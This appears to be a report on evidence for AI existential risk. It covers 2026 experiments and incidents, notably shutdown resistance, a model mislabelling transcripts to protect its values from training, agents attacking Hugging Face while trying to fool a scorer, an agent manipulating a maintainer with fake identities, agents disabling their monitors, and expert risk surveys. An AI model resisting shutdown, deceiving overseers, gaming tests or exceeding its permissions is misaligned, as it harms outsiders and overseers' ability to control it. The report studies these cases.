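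The experimenters allowed the shortcut in two further versions, but it helped with the task in only one of them. Models took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help. This is evidence that they chose it partly because it was useful, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. It isn't evidence that they are willing to break rules, since a sensible employee would also ignore a permitted shortcut that didn't help.

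The budget task is a small example of an AI competing with people for resources, since the credits belonged to other staff. The official route was blocked, and a model called GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short. It transferred exactly 500 from the other team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke a rule to get what it needed, but it did not try to build up a reserve. If the argument about AIs seizing resources is right, we would expect a more ambitious agent to do so.

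Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against the users' wishes. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when procedures were blocked. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did instead giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the low rates. Models clearly said they might be in a test in only 11 runs, though others may have suspected it without saying so. But the seven tasks were short, covered only a narrow range of what an AI agent might do at work, and gave the models little to gain.

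### How models rank human lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models what they would prefer, rather than observing how they act. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them pick one from each pair. Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest models gave circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, less than 1% of the time.

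Consistent answers make it possible to work out exchange rates between lives. The researchers fitted a curve to the value a model placed on N people of a given kind:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for two countries, while b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. One life in the second country then has a value of 2.3, which is about ln 10, so the model values it as highly as ten lives in the first. The researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as highly as roughly ten American lives. GPT-4o might deny this preference if asked directly.

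GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The paper's introduction describes AIs as valuing their own existence over human wellbeing, but this comparison used years of good health, not survival, and it is unclear what a year of good health would mean for GPT-4o. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model would let someone die to stay switched on.

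Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI power through force, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models also disliked outcomes in which their own strongest preferences had changed. This fits the prediction that agents will want to keep their goals, but the researchers say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

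Jaipersaud and Creager tested whether a model's choice between options A and B predicts its behaviour. They made Qwen choose with a single letter and then asked it to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a harmful choice, but only about 3% of the time after a refusal. So a stated preference can predict what a model does next when both options are in front of it. It is much harder to predict what an agent will do over weeks of work, when nobody has reduced its situation to two options.

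### Protecting values from training

In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure in newer models. In one scenario, the model was a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment that it thought would leave another AI unable to withdraw its consent. They ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did, but all of these models sometimes interfered openly, in 2 to 13 of their 20 runs.

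In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to show whether its suspicion affected what it did.

A second experiment had better controls. The researchers asked models to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the AI had refused on moral grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told some models that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts when told this, but in only 3.3% of attempts when told that developers would penalise the "compliant" label instead.

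The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so the difference must come from what Opus 4.8 expected developers to do with its answer. This is closer to a real aim than blackmail in a story, because the model's behaviour changed each time in the direction that would protect the same values. But wording mattered here too. A stricter definition of compliance cut the error rate of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a usable label.

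The refusals in the transcripts concerned mass surveillance and experiments designed to distress AIs. Claude was therefore defending values that many people share, but it still misled the people who relied on its labels. The experiment supports the worry that people could lose control even to an AI with good intentions, but it gives no reason to think that such an AI would want them dead.

These results can't show whether AI behaviour is getting better or worse overall. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to make particular models fail, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the sabotage case, so a low failure rate for another model might mean only that they hadn't found its weakness. They want researchers to build fixed, shared tests that don't favour any one developer's models.

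### Refusing to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested resistance to shutdown more directly, in a study that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines in detail. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

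The researchers had not yet told the models to allow the shutdown. When they did, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted. When they told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, by carrying on to the next task, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more when told this.

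So these models probably kept going because they had been told to finish the problems. That alone doesn't refute the theory, because Russell's machine also resists being switched off only to complete its task. The better evidence against the theory is that most of the models stopped when people clearly asked them to.

Thorstad compares this with his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things it finds in the street but drops them when he tells it to. The dog's preference changes when someone objects. Schlatter's first test measured only what models do before anyone has asked them to stop. Once people do ask, an AI that cares what they want has a reason to comply, and it may also learn from the request about bad results it had missed.

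### From a maths test to a catastrophe

Thorstad mainly criticizes an argument that draws a much larger conclusion from tests like these. The argument is that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, so some future models probably will too unless developers intervene, and that they will do so even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. He does not expect critics to dispute the first two claims. He thinks the evidence falls far short of supporting the third, because Schlatter's team studied a single task that involved no significant harm, the resistance came mostly from Grok 4, and clearer instructions seem to remove it.

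Thorstad notes that both Schlatter's and Lynch's teams acknowledge how limited their tests are. Lynch and colleagues call their cases "early warning signs" and say that concrete examples help developers measure such failures and build safeguards. That purpose is reasonable whether or not the tests predict a catastrophe.

Other studies have partly answered the complaint about a single harmless task. In Anthropic's fictional scenarios, models could blackmail people and even cause a death. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used seven tasks, some involving shutdown controls, but found that rule-breaking was much rarer. These results make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a quirk of one test, but they don't suggest that it is common.

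The point about Grok 4 is less reassuring than Thorstad suggests, because the argument he criticises concerns only "some" future systems, and a single badly trained one could cause the harm if it were powerful enough. But if capability itself produced the resistance, GPT-5 should have resisted about as much as Grok 4. It resisted less, which suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal.

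No test can fully answer his objection about catastrophe, because no model in these experiments could have taken control of the world by misbehaving. Pessimists can still suspect that an AI would behave well only until it could take control, though good behaviour in small matters is at least a little evidence against this.

Much therefore depends on how well training carries over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that every goal consistent with a model's training is equally likely, so training places no limits on the model's goals in new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one.

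Kutasov and colleagues' results support both sides. Training Claude on conversations about other people's moral dilemmas made it much less likely to blackmail anyone, so training can carry over to quite different situations, as Thorstad expects. But training Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test carried over poorly. How well training carries over seems to depend on the kind of training, and a theorem that doesn't distinguish between kinds can't predict it.

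Developers could also try to train AI to be neutral about how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to prolong the game. Suppose a short game yields one coin and a long game two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets two, while an agent trained to be neutral presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit if longer games offer more coins. He doubts that accepting this loss is worthwhile without better evidence that AI would resist shutdown when it mattered.

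## What AI agents did to people and organisations in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real companies and tried to trick real people. Anthropic's researchers had written a fictional scenario to elicit harmful behaviour in their blackmail experiments, but nobody had done so in these cases. Most of the agents were taking tests of hacking skill, so they had been told to attack something, but not the outsiders they attacked.

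### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third was Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths in a takeover appear earlier in this report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces how the attack began.

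Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. The people who made the test estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

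Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They could probably have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have checked how they got them. But the agents believed, apparently wrongly, that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they had cheated. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in running the test, largely in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked.

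Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their reasons for joining. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many had both reasons, but the scorer was the main one for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This partly corrects early accounts such as Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

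OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account and a computer that belonged to customers of two other companies. OpenAI calls all this a "byproduct" of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

The agents often recognised that they had no permission to do this. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to private data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting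 a human, and none did so.

### What the agents gathered and what they gave up

Of the same 100 agents, 66 also sought credentials or computing infrastructure that the whole group could use. Often they had no specific plan for how breaking into Hugging Face would help, beyond looking for something that might be useful. In the cloud budget test, GLM-5.1 took only enough to cover its shortfall. These agents collected access before they had a specific use for it, which is closer to what the theory of instrumental goals predicts.

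The agents were much less protective of themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Many of them had little time left or thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

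This doesn't contradict instrumental convergence, because an agent whose goal is a group's success has less reason to keep itself running if the rest of the group can carry on. People might then find it harder to stop the group by switching off a few members. In this case, the attack did lose momentum on 12 July, when many agents, including all eleven of the most important coordinators, stopped at once for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later, and some of them waited after detecting that their credentials no longer worked.

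About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran without the usual safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The attack is therefore good evidence of what training for persistence can produce, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer's AI would do.

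### A maintainer who refused

The agents at Hugging Face mostly had to get past computers, but in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent had to get past a person. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that had to find protected data in a simulated network. The agent decided it could reach the data by slipping malicious code into a real open-source project, but one of the project's maintainers had to approve the change.

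The agent looked up the maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When a GitHub user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and replaced it with a different malicious version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer refused to approve it, and AISI found no evidence that the agent had done real harm.

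This agent treated a person as a problem to be solved, and its solution was manipulation, one of Clark's alternatives to killing people. But the agent could only send messages and files, so its choice is no evidence of what it would have done if it could have physically hurt the maintainer.

AISI says that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and that deception emerged "as a by-product of pursuing the task". In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route, which probably encouraged the agents to try others. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed.

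Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, and in one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine cases are not all independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

### Whether the agent knew the people were real

In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent had reasoned that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but iTnews reports that the agent seems to have thought the developers were part of the test.

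AISI and Anthropic published further findings in October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 carried on even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that it might cause harm and went ahead anyway. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, while the rate for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%.

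If the agent had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, this information should have stopped it. Perhaps Mythos 5 didn't believe what it was told, since AISI found that it often classed real targets as simulated to justify its actions. Either way, people can't rely on such a model to stop when they tell it that someone will get hurt. The other models' lower rates suggest that this depends heavily on how developers train a model, as did the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 in the shutdown tests. The 83% applies only to replays from one moment well into the task, so it isn't the chance that Mythos 5 will attack someone in an ordinary job.

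### Breaches during misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They had access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and they mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

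The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but kept going. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it concluded the target was real.

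Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had not previously encountered, and the package sent the company's credentials to Mythos 5. This is a clear case of harm as a side effect, because none of the agent's aims involved the company.

Anthropic saw no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" and blames the breaches more on how it ran the tests than on the models' values. That seems right for the runs in which a model was simply mistaken, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, since correcting its mistake made no difference. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, though the company had never agreed to that.

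### Cases outside hacking tests

Better containment would have prevented most of the damage these agents did, and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) notes that some critics blame the companies' poor security. A sceptic could say that the agents attacked people because their developers had told them to hack, removed their safeguards and failed to contain them, but better containment wouldn't have changed what the agents were willing to do.

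By late October, developers had also disclosed cases in which nobody had asked the AI to hack anything. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The form was marked as spam and no detective received it, according to the Associated Press.

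Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes two more cases. A Claude agent working on a statistics project got past a paywall, without being asked, to collect voter totals for the state of Georgia. Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form, but couldn't open it and submitted the real one. In October OpenAI also reported that agents had switched off or weakened the monitoring of their own work, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

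These cases partly answer the sceptic's objection, because they show that agents overstep their instructions in routine work too. But they were far less serious, and in the police and voter cases it isn't clear that the agent knowingly overrode anyone's wishes.

### How close this comes to the scenario

None of these investigations found an agent that aimed to harm people or take power from them. This offers only limited reassurance, because the machine in the Riemann example has no such aim either, and some of these agents behaved like it on a small scale. The incidents count against the reply that an AI would need to be malicious to harm anyone.

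These incidents give much less support to the claim that an AI would remove people altogether. The agents wanted to pass a test, and most of them needed a credential or an approval from outsiders rather than their removal. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer but showed only rare and weak signs of hiding from people, which a secret plan to disempower humanity would require. Their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

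The evidence that people can lose control of AI agents is stronger, though in this case the loss was temporary. OpenAI traces the first messages between its agents to May. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to agents that were using an internal system to communicate, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. The agents got this freedom without overpowering anyone, because people failed to see how serious the warning signs were.

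### What incident reports cannot show

We can't work out from these cases how often AI agents harm outsiders. Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in about one in 12. These rates differ so much partly because the two organisations counted different things in different tests. METR had documented 44 earlier incidents of agents defying users, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We can't calculate a rate from those incidents without also knowing how many tasks went well.

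Some cases probably remain undiscovered. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third. Anthropic had searched 141,006 runs, but in September it disclosed a fourth case, as *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported. The research lab Transluce found signs that agents had tried to break into a Canadian government site in May and June, but it reported them only in late September and couldn't say with confidence whose agents they were. Agents that hide well are also less likely to appear in the record, so the known cases may understate how deceptive AI is.

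Companies control much of the evidence. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that those reports usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI gave the outside investigators an unusual amount of such material, but it also chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report.

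Even with the full text, the agents' motives are hard to establish. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. An agent's stated reason may also not be what caused its behaviour, as when Mythos 5 kept deciding that real people were simulated.

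Researchers can test a motive better by replaying an episode with one fact changed and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. They did this with Mythos 5, but couldn't with the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers.

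## What experts and the public expect

After the break-ins of summer 2026, several people who had helped build advanced AI said publicly that it might kill everyone. Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of making a language model. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

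The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

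These numbers are further apart than they look. If the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 1% a year, while 70% over three years would mean about 33% a year. Williams's condition explains some of this thirtyfold difference, but probably not all of it.

Some of the September warnings were about loss of control, which people could survive, rather than extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

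People who are worried are also more likely to speak up. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom discussed extinction. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Finding out whether such views are typical requires asking researchers who haven't volunteered them.

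### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, Katja Grace's group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, in which the median estimates were a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20% chance of an extremely good one.

The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

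AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

The median and the mean differ because a minority gave very high answers. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55% would have the same median and nearly the same mean as the whole survey. The 55% answer would contribute 11 of the 18 percentage points in that mean.

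Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance would call for much the same policy, which is to make it far smaller. The reply is persuasive about whether to act, but the size of the risk still matters in deciding how much to give up to reduce it.

The low response rate may have biased the results. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up about 34% of those invited; if they were half as likely, they would make up about 68%. Portfolio also reports that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

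People who see a high chance of disaster can still be hopeful. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 survey, 59% of the respondents who were pessimistic on balance still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a smaller survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. More than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall.

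### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to a disaster, depending on the wording of the question. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes produced the lowest figure, and questions that named extinction or disempowerment produced the higher ones.

Question wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of dates. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked out an answer to whichever question they received, and they may have done the same when asked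 about extinction.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts frames the extinction question. One worry is that people take a danger more seriously once someone has named it. Portfolio describes another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, that provides some evidence for this. It used an open question, and only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern. But the two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely.

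AI Impacts' *FAQ* partly answers the criticism. It explains that respondents in 2023 each got one of three versions of the question at random, and that the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%. One odd phrase is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though wording shared by all three versions could still have affected it.

All the versions also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. Suppose one researcher sees a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that people survive without power, and another sees the reverse. Both would answer 10%, though the first thinks extinction is nine times as likely as the second does. A newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers also combined the two outcomes, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors in that poll answered between 60% and 80%, which could mean that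 they expect people to die or only to lose control.

Forecasters gave a lower estimate for extinction alone. Participants in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That question also had an end date and different respondents, so the wording can't explain the whole difference.

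A looser definition has the opposite effect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM reports that they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, so this result is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

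The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that organisers asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about AI than most.

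### Polls of the public

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Asked whether AI would become too advanced for humans to control, 63% said it would. At least a tenth of the sample therefore thought a loss of control was likely but did not say the same of destruction, a distinction that the surveys of researchers can't show.

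It is hard to tell whether the public is far more worried than the experts, because "somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning. One person might use it for a 20% chance and another only for something more likely than not.

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, also described in Portfolio, provides better evidence that experts and the public differ. In it, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. The public's gloomier view doesn't seem to come from expecting faster progress. In a separate panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts.

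### Why informed people disagree

Two people can also give the same probability for different reasons. In 2024, Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which includes Ngo's second species argument. Someone who answers 10% might accept several of these arguments or none of them.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons people give in public for their views on AI, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third model combined the results. The models also filled in premises that guests left unstated, and sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. Two human reviewers checked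 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and 196 drew no objection from either reviewer.

On existential risk, 106 conclusions were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues compared each pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one from a different guest, and found that 82% of the pairs directly contradicted each other. They then looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement:

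| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often guests used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Pessimists and optimists disagreed less than expected about what AI can do now, but more than expected about what will happen and why. If this is right, more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may not settle the argument, because both sides could agree on what happened and still disagree about what a more capable system would do.

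The leading pessimistic argument, made in 14 chains by 12 guests, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists replied in 10 chains that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and in six that AI lacks the drives to harm us because it is a product of human design, not evolution. These counts measure how often guests used an argument, not how many listeners it convinced, and they depend on whom one podcast host invited.

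Direct attempts to persuade have had little success. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which experts with opposing views worked together for months, but their views barely converged.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a prominent optimist. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, giving people time to develop countermeasures. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead, and that people will have AI assistants that block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because it would require hugely complex software that never had a fault.

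LeCun's comparison works well for dangers people can recover from. A filter that stops 999 of 1,000 attacks is excellent if the one it misses is an annoying email, but not if that attack kills everybody. His case therefore depends on AI failures staying small enough to correct, and Yampolskiy denies that they will. Other dissenters object to different steps in the argument. Thorstad doubts that AI systems would want enough power to disempower humanity, Boudry points out that people still choose which systems survive, and Barnett expects humans and AI to reach a settlement.

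### Forecasts nobody can check

People trust a weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain if it rains on about one in ten such days. Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction could happen only once and would leave no one alive to check the forecast. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2036, that will be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate, because a risk of a little over 10% already makes survival much more likely than extinction.

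The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about events that people can check. For instance, its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. A good record on such questions would be a reason to listen to a forecaster, but much weaker evidence that they could predict a superintelligence, since none of the questions would have involved one.

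AI researchers' expertise also covers only part of the question. They know more than most people about how AI systems learn and fail, but whether an AI would trade with humans or fight them depends on economics and strategy too. Even their forecasts about AI have changed a lot. In 2016 they predicted a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. By 2024 they had shortened that to 18 years.

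Their opinions show that more than a fringe takes the danger seriously. They give little support to the view that doom is nearly certain, since about three quarters of the researchers in the latest survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 25%. But many respondents don't necessarily provide much evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The models had learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers were not 241 independent estimates. AI researchers also read one another's work, and many may be repeating an estimate that began with a few people.
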